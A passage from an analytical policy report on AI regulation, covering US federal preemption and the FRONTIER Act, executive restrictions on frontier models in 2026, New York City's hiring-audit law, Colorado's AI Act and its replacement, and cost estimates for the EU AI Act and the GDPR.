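President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws officials judged onerous. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. Just Security reports that the White House has since asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

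Salib forecast no federal action on AI safety "anytime soon". He was right about Congress, which had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026. He was also right that states might copy each other instead of writing incompatible laws, although they copied SB 53 and not RAISE. Ball and Rozenshtein warned that one state's rules could become the national standard without being the best ones, and California's narrow definition of a reportable incident did spread this way.

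Their reading of Congress has held up less well. In 2024 they suggested that its failure to regulate AI models might be deliberate rather than the result of gridlock, in which case state rules would undermine a national decision. But in 2025 almost every senator voted against stopping the states from regulating AI.

### A federal law in exchange for a bar on state rules

After the 99–1 vote, members of Congress who wanted preemption had to offer something in return. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined disclosure, incident reporting and audits for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

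Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI and supports regulating catastrophic risk, yet he agrees with Frazier that states lack the capacity to do it well. A developer can satisfy California's rules with a framework that contains very little, as he thinks xAI has done. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete by being lenient. Under the draft, the US Department of Commerce could set minimum standards for frameworks, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could license auditors and revoke their licences.

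Bullock wasn't certain that Commerce would use these powers, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been sceptical of AI safety concerns. The draft also didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Still, Bullock thought it would be reasonable to give up the three state laws in exchange for a federal law that covered the same issues.

The bar on state rules went further than that. No earlier federal statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure what it covered. Courts have often looked at a state law's effect rather than its wording. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law didn't let states do. On similar reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule for chatbots used by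 children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried most that the bar would block stronger state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

Whether such a bargain is better than no federal law depends on the state laws it removes or prevents. In another invented case, a federal law bars state rules for three years. From the second year, its duties are worth $100 million a year more than the state laws they replace. Without the bar, states would have an even chance of passing stronger frontier laws, worth $150 million a year in the last two of those years. A broad bar would also remove other state laws, such as child safety rules, worth $30 million a year.

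| Effect over three years, $ million | Broad bar | Narrow bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal duties | +200 | +200 |
| Compliance costs saved by having one set of rules | +30 | +20 |
| Stronger state frontier laws lost | −150 | −150 |
| Other state laws lost | −90 | 0 |
| Net effect | −10 | +70 |

Narrowing preemption makes the bargain worthwhile, but only while it is uncertain whether stronger state laws will pass. If their chance of passing rises from 50% to 80%, the loss from blocking them grows to $240 million, and even the narrow bargain loses $20 million. California's turn towards audits and shutdown powers in late 2026 therefore made preemption more costly than it had looked in June.

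Uniformity is most valuable when having the same rule everywhere matters more than what the rule is. Ball and Rozenshtein compare AI models with electrical outlets, which would be a nuisance if every state had its own design. Uniformity matters less for disclosure rules, because a company can usually write one document that satisfies the strictest state. A single federal rule would save companies more if states made contradictory demands or each sent in its own auditors, as Frazier feared.

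In testimony for a hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer cited aviation, railways and food and drug safety as industries in which Congress had overridden state rules. A federal agency also regulates safety in each of these industries, which makes them good precedents for replacing state rules with federal ones. They are poor precedents for the 2025 moratorium, because it would have blocked state AI rules without replacing them.

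A federal floor would avoid most of this trade-off by setting minimum duties and letting states add to them. Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, favours this for risks such as national security and existential safety, because several legislatures working at once will try more ideas than one. But a floor gives up most of the uniformity that industry and many Republicans want in return for accepting federal duties. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal AI framework will help consumers and industry only if it overrides state law. A floor is therefore better for safety but probably less likely to pass.

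### The narrower bill

Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later its sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a much narrower bar on state rules. States could not impose new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic AI risk. They could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. Read literally, the bar also wouldn't stop a state from giving itself the power to shut down a dangerous model.

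The bill is also stronger than the state laws in some ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the hack of Hugging Face would probably have counted. A licensed outside organisation would judge whether the very largest developers' precautions are adequate, not only whether those developers follow their own plans. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

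The bill uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and officials could raise it by regulation but not lower it. As the threshold goes out of date, states would be unable to fill the gap with their own disclosure or audit rules. The summary also gives no expiry date for the bar on such rules, whereas the bar in the June draft would have ended after three years.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed something that could pass, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Peters, another co-sponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the first draft. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this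 Summer*, 2026). Critics could by then describe a better law than RAISE, which met Salib's first condition, but they still had little reason to expect it soon.

### Regulation without a statute

Salib was wrong about the executive branch. In 2025 he described the Trump administration as "stridently opposed" to AI safety regulation, which matched its statements at the time. The administration's position changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. At the start of June the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' cyberattack capabilities. Companies could give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

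On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no practical way to block only foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

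Officials can already take a model off the market without any AI statute, so that power is part of the baseline for judging a federal AI bill. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power to suspend a model, but subject to rules.

| | Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent |
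| Reasons | No public finding required | A written basis for every order, with full findings for a final one |
| Appeal | Exempt from most ordinary court review | A fast hearing where the secretary must justify the order, then federal court |
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate once the secretary serves the order |
| Duration | No fixed limit; 19 days in this case | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
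| Predictability | No published test for which models are too dangerous | A test based on more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act almost as quickly, because the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning in an emergency, but it would allow less flexibility. The Act would require Commerce to show that a disaster on that scale was "present or impending", whereas Commerce could act against Anthropic's models without showing this. Whether that flexibility was good depends on how dangerous the models were. Bullock thinks the order may have been justified, but he objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers not designed for AI.

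Improvising can be expensive. If users gained $10 million a day from the two models, 19 days without them cost $190 million, which is more than six years of compliance at the $30 million a year assumed earlier for SB 53. The order may have been worth that if the danger was real. If not, a hearing that ended the order after five days would have saved users $140 million. Even when no order comes, companies may delay a safe model because they can't tell what officials will object to, or release a dangerous one because nobody has asked them not to.

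The bill would make government action more predictable, but not completely. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of "impending" catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, but they could cite a different reason, such as espionage, to act in other ways. The word "impending" is also as open to argument as the "unreasonable" risk that Frazier criticised in RAISE. The difference is that a company could argue the point at a hearing and before a judge.

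The voluntary programme doesn't replace disclosure either. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about the programme. Officials may learn a great deal from early access to models, but the public and state legislators learn almost nothing. The state laws therefore kept most of their value as a source of public information even after the federal government began to intervene.

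### A bill drafted by a company it would regulate

In October 2026 Anthropic proposed its own draft federal bill. An AI developer knows better than most legislators which safety tests work and what they cost. It also stands to gain from rules that it already meets and its rivals would struggle to meet, which is one way regulatory capture begins.

A company can write that advantage into clauses that look neutral. For example, the usual compute threshold might exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and few legislators could have known this before the company wrote about its training in December. Anthropic also has its own reason to want limits on emergency orders, because it just lost two models for 19 days. But the right to a hearing would protect its competitors and their customers too.

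A company's authorship is therefore a reason to check a bill closely, but not to reject it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, firms can profit from a rule that also makes products safer. Legislators can ask the company which of its current models the bill would cover and which of its past incidents it would have had to report. They can also ask who would choose the auditors and which state laws the bill would override. Anthropic hasn't always sided with those who want to restrain the states. Weinberg recalls that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 as "far too blunt an instrument".

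Any federal bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will have to start again in a new Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports that some members of that Congress want heavy regulation, but the president prefers a light touch and can veto their bills. Someone who opposed RAISE in June 2025 in order to wait for Congress may soon have waited 19 months.

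## Hiring and lending rules in New York City and Colorado that barely took effect

New York City and Colorado passed laws on AI software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. New York City's law covers only hiring and promotion. The city has been able to enforce it since July 2023, but few employers visibly follow it. Colorado's law was much broader, but the state replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it would have taken effect.

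### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer can't use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio".

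Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool passes. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

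The employer must publish a summary of the audit. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, though a general notice on its jobs page is enough. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The theory was that job seekers would avoid employers with poor results, and that employers would then demand fairer software.

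Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can therefore buy the same software, and only the one that relies on it more needs an audit.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data. The law puts the duty on employers, but the vendors that build the tools usually hold the information, so it may burden the wrong firm, a problem that also appears in Laufer and colleagues' model.

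### The search for audits at 391 employers

Four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

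The students found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send by email. But an employer may also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

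Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that should comply and don't. Later writers sometimes miss this distinction. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, describes all 391 employers as "covered employers", though nobody knows whether the law covers them all. The 391 were also mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

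### What the published audits show

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The audited tools may have been fair, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

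Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish them. A low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and such a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which would total at most $547,500 for a single violation that continued all year.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count the audit in the 53%.

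They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 84 out of 240, or 35%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If all 40 were women and advanced, the ratio would be 1.03. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this test to the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure drops to 28%.

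Some audits were close to worthless. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the software treats people.

Even an accurate overall ratio can hide a disparity in one type of job. At the Barcelona agency, women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, but *Applied and Filtered* reports an impact ratio of only 0.758 for women on shortlists for full-time jobs. A New York-style audit would miss this disparity if it pooled full-time and part-time jobs.

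### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department responsible for enforcement mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

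The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Wright and colleagues had thought the law let the department investigate only after a complaint, but the comptroller found that the department could look for violations itself and rarely did. So the lack of enforcement was partly the department's choice. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the comptroller called such actions rare.

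The department agreed to carry out 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. But it refused to find out why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is a poor defence, because under this law there would be little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

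The promised changes may have improved enforcement, but there is little public sign of it. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed AI employment rules and still presented the comptroller's criticism as the notable recent development under the city's law.

### Is a rule that few employers follow harmless?

A law that few employers follow costs little. Gerchick and colleagues found audits on the websites of 31 organisations. If each spent $50,000 a year on compliance (an invented figure), the total would be $1.55 million. If an unfair rejection costs an applicant $10,000 on average, the law would have to prevent 155 of them a year to break even. That is a small number for New York City, but nobody has shown that the law prevents any unfair rejections.

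The law's most likely direct benefit comes from employers that stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that employers were pulling back, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used these tools for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. If a tool has an impact ratio of 0.84 and the company's human recruiters have a ratio of 0.75, dropping the tool makes hiring less fair, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' ratio.

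The law also does some harm. An employer that complies pays for an audit and risks a lawsuit, while a competitor that quietly treats itself as exempt avoids both. The law can also create false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues quote early news stories claiming that companies now had to prove their software was free of bias. They also quote a vendor who presented an audit as a guarantee against bias, though the published version of that audit left out basic figures. An applicant who believed such claims might not challenge an unfair rejection. But the students had trouble finding these audits even with training, so the audits probably misled few applicants.

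Local Law 144 has done almost nothing to protect job seekers. It has been more useful as an experiment, because it showed how employers respond when they can decide whether a disclosure law applies to them. Wright and colleagues make a somewhat stronger case for the law. They think its best chance of changing the industry is to make employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need those tools.

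Another three years of weak enforcement would add little to what the experiment has already shown. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want all audits in one public register. With both changes, anyone could see that an employer known to use such a tool but missing from the register was breaking the law. Neither change would require employers to stop using a biased tool.

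### Colorado's broader law

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 required much more than publishing statistics. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance and health care. It distinguished developers, who make or substantially modify such systems, from deployers, who use them. If a bank bought software to assess loan applicants, the software company would be the developer and the bank the deployer.

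The Act would have required both to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, even if unintentional. The developer would have had to tell the bank about the system's known risks and limits and publish a summary of how it managed them. The bank would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year, and tell applicants it was using AI. Rejected applicants would have had a right to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human where feasible. Small deployers were exempt from some of these duties. Only the state attorney general could have enforced the Act.

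Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but criticised it in his signing statement. He worried that it would burden the state's technology industry and add to a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent, and he asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. Federal employment law had long covered unintentional discrimination, so this part of the bill was less novel than Polis suggested. The larger change was that companies would have had to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

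Lawmakers spent the next two years trying to revise the Act (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). They first postponed it to 30 June 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, also said he would not enforce the Act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the xAI case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

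### Passing a law first and repairing it later

Colorado simplified its AI law by removing the law's central duty. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that companies no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as notice, record-keeping and human review. From January, someone refused a loan should be able to learn that software was involved and get a person to reconsider. But the new law doesn't require the bank to check for bias before using the software.

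Commentators disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift towards the real-world results of AI systems. Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that it still applies broadly to AI in important decisions. Critics had attacked the 2024 Act as too broad, burdensome and uncertain, according to Byte Back (2026), and the replacement addresses all three complaints. But a legislature can always make a law less burdensome by requiring less. The replacement is a clear success only if the burdens of the duties it removed would have outweighed their benefits, and nobody can tell, because those duties never applied.

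By early December 2026, two and a half years after Polis signed the first law, neither version had given anyone an enforceable right. Companies had spent money preparing for rules that never took effect, but there is no reliable total of how much. The state has not published a cost estimate even for the replacement law, an omission Crenshaw (2026) complains about on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

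The 2024 Act could still have been worth passing if it made its replacement more likely. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 companies each spent $20,000 preparing for the Act, and half of that work, such as listing where they use AI, is still useful under the new law. The other $10 million would have been wasted. If the replacement has a net value of $20 million a year for five years, it is worth $100 million. The 2024 Act would then break even if it raised the chance of getting the replacement by 10 percentage points.

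Colorado's 2024 Act may well have helped a narrower law to pass, because it changed what would happen if lawmakers did nothing. Before 2024, a company that disliked AI rules only had to block a bill. Afterwards, blocking every revision would have let the original Act take effect, so opponents had a reason to accept a narrower law. This is the best argument for passing a law first and repairing it later.

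However, the threat weakened each time the start date moved, and again when the judge blocked enforcement. By May 2026 businesses had less to fear from the original Act, which may help explain why they got so much of it removed. Passing a flawed law also gave opponents something to attack. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists federal pressure and a delay to European rules among the reasons for the change. A bipartisan committee recommended the new approach, and might have produced a similar law even if the original Act had never passed.

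Colorado's rules aren't final yet. In October 2026 the attorney general's office published draft rules for the new law and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding, and wants companies to have at least a year after the final rules before they must comply. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer and children's organisations in asking for stronger rules. Lenient enforcement at the start is reasonable if the office says when it will end. Without an end date, Colorado could repeat New York City's experience, particularly because a focus on intentional violations would leave out unintentional bias.

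### What other governments could learn from the two laws

New York City let a flawed law take effect while Colorado kept postponing one, so only New York's law produced evidence about AI in hiring. Its 116 audits are poor, but researchers could test them, and Gerchick and colleagues turned them into an open dataset and ten recommendations for future laws. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for the audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes the problems they met so that other cities and states could write better rules. They sell such services, but they also had practical experience that nobody could have gained before the law took effect.

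Colorado's delay spared companies from duties that might have been badly designed, but it also meant that nobody learned whether those duties worked. No bank published a summary of its risks, and no applicant tested the right of appeal. Supporters can fairly count the law as a contribution because it gave other states a template, though those states were copying an untested design. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill on high-risk AI in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

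Illinois avoided one of New York City's main mistakes. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notice, as Cunningham and Witt explain. An Illinois employer that discovers its software is discriminating can't comply by publishing the figures. If the failures in New York City helped persuade Illinois legislators to include the prohibition, that is a benefit of the city's law. But they may equally have included it because they were extending the discrimination law they already had.

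## The European Union's AI Act and what broad rules cost

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties much like the ones Colorado repealed on companies that sell hiring and lending software. It also covers exam marking, surgical robots, factory machinery and the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Opponents have warned about its cost since 2021, most often citing €31 billion, about 13 times what the underlying study's own assumptions imply. The most expensive duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure what they cost or prevent. The duties on general-purpose models already apply and fall on far fewer companies, so they could be worth having even if the rest of the Act isn't.

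### What companies have to do

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next level covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants, marking exams and controlling safety functions in machines. Companies that sell such systems must check their training data, keep records, test for accuracy and let a person oversee the system. They also need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. For a third group, which includes chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new duties for most other systems.

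A separate chapter requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of these models must also look for and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, so this part of the Act should become outdated more slowly than California's law.

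### Where the €31 billion came from

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made the main cost estimate in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote for the Commission. They imagined a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks needed to meet five requirements. These took about 343 hours a year at €32 an hour. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time brought the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

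Companies would do some of this work without a law, which Renda and colleagues estimated would reduce the added cost to €18,629, or 11%, by 2025. They also assumed that only one system in ten would be high-risk. The ranges in the table come from two forecasts of how fast the AI market would grow.

| Assumption | Yearly cost per system | EU total in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules cover all AI, and firms do none of the work already | €29,277 | €5.5–11.4 billion |
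| The rules cover all AI, but firms do some of the work anyway | €18,629 | €3.5–7.3 billion |
| The rules cover a tenth of AI, and firms do some of the work anyway | €18,629 | €347–726 million |

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller 2021), published in July 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost at €31 billion over five years. For 2021 to 2025, the upper estimates in the first row's series add up to €31.3 billion, and those in the last row's add up to €2.4 billion. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's reply published by CEPS, objected that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to every AI system in Europe, including the great majority that the high-risk rules would not cover.

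Mueller had already argued in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on what fraction of systems the law treats as high-risk. That is a fair point, since the one-in-ten share was an assumption. But his own paper counted about 35% of the economy as high-risk, and at that share the five-year total would be €8.5 billion.

He also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He seems to have assumed that investment falls by the same percentage as costs rise. If a tenth of systems become 17% more expensive, the average cost of AI rises by 1.7%, and the fall in investment depends on how buyers and developers respond.

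*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the €31 billion figure in its headline after the figure had been corrected. Bonefeld-Dahl also gave a yearly cost of €3.3 billion, which matches the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The corresponding estimate for the EU was €726 million.

The lower figures also have problems. Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice, which they found costs €250 to €1,600 an hour. A hundred hours at the lowest rate would more than double the yearly cost of a system. On the other hand, they estimated the number of systems by dividing total AI spending by €170,000, so a single €17 million system counts as a hundred systems, each needing its own records. They priced the requirements before the EU had settled the text and didn't put a price on the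 benefits.

### Why small firms pay more

The table also leaves out the quality management system, which is the largest cost for a small firm that doesn't have one. Renda and colleagues estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. At the lower setup estimate, a firm with one €170,000 product would spend €264,400 in the first year, more than it spent developing the product, while a firm with 20 such products would spend about €13,000 on each. They warned that this could keep new firms out of lightly regulated industries and weaken competition.

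Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment, saying that most companies that make AI already have such a system. That is plausible for a medical device maker, which needs one under existing law, but much less plausible for a start-up that sells CV-sorting software.

Industry estimates have since risen. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 people at between €320,000 and €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) explains in a letter that the higher figure comes from a German study and includes more than €200,000 for outside certification and about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, so it counts at least one yearly expense as a start-up cost. The certification figure is about ten times the €16,800 to €23,000 that Renda and colleagues expected for a single product. Early prices may well be high, because few certifiers know how to test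 AI. But the Act lets companies assess most hiring and lending systems themselves, without paying a certifier.

The break-even calculation is more useful for a single system than for the whole of Europe. Suppose a wrongful rejection costs a job applicant €10,000. At €18,629 a year per system, the rules pay for themselves if they prevent two wrongful rejections a year. On Bonefeld-Dahl's highest figures, with the start-up cost spread over five years, the yearly cost is €270,000 and the rules have to prevent 27 rejections. A tool that screens 50,000 people a year could easily make that many avoidable mistakes, but one that screens 200 probably couldn't, even though its maker would have most of the same paperwork. The Act sorts systems by purpose and gives much less weight to the number of people they affect.

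### What the GDPR did to apps

These estimates leave out products that companies never build because of the rules. The best evidence on this effect comes from an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

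Losing apps that nobody uses does little harm, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of all launches also discourages many future successes. If one app in a hundred becomes a hit, 1,000 launches produce ten hits and 500 produce five. In the data, the number of new apps that quickly reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues modeled what people gain from having a choice of apps and estimated that the lower launch rate would eventually cut those gains by 32%.

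Other events may explain part of the drop. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford pointed out in a 2022 reply that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed in the quarter when the GDPR took effect, though the law applied there too. The comparison is imperfect because Apple had always removed old apps, but a law that made a third of apps unviable should have visibly affected both stores. Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected apps to compare with, since the GDPR protects European users wherever the developer is based.

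The purge weakens the estimate of apps lost more than the estimate of the welfare loss, which depends on new launches. But Google was also tightening its review of new apps, which could have reduced launches too. A survey that Janßen and colleagues ran among 650 German developers avoids this problem. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Europeans did lose some apps because of the GDPR, but the 32% figure is probably too high.

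### What people got in return

Evidence on the GDPR's benefits is mixed. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising and tracking technology. A week after the law took effect, the average site used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors, but the reduction was gone by the end of 2018. In the meantime the market had become more concentrated, because websites tended to drop smaller suppliers.

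In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found a clearer benefit. They compared travel websites' European visitors with visitors from elsewhere and found that the share of European visitors a data company could observe fell by about 12.5%, which suggests that some people were using their new right to refuse. But the company could follow the remaining visitors for longer. In a 2021 study of nearly two million Android apps, Kollnig and his colleagues saw little change in how many contained trackers.

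Neither kind of study can show whether the GDPR made Europeans better off. Janßen and colleagues measured what people gain from using apps, but didn't subtract what they lose when an app sells their data. The privacy studies counted trackers and visible users, but didn't measure how much people value the added privacy. Suppose apps are worth €100 a year to the average user. If the GDPR eventually cuts that by 32%, the extra privacy has to be worth €32 a year to the average user to break even, or about €16 if Google caused half of the loss. People disagree widely about whether privacy is worth that much, and many don't know what data their apps collect.

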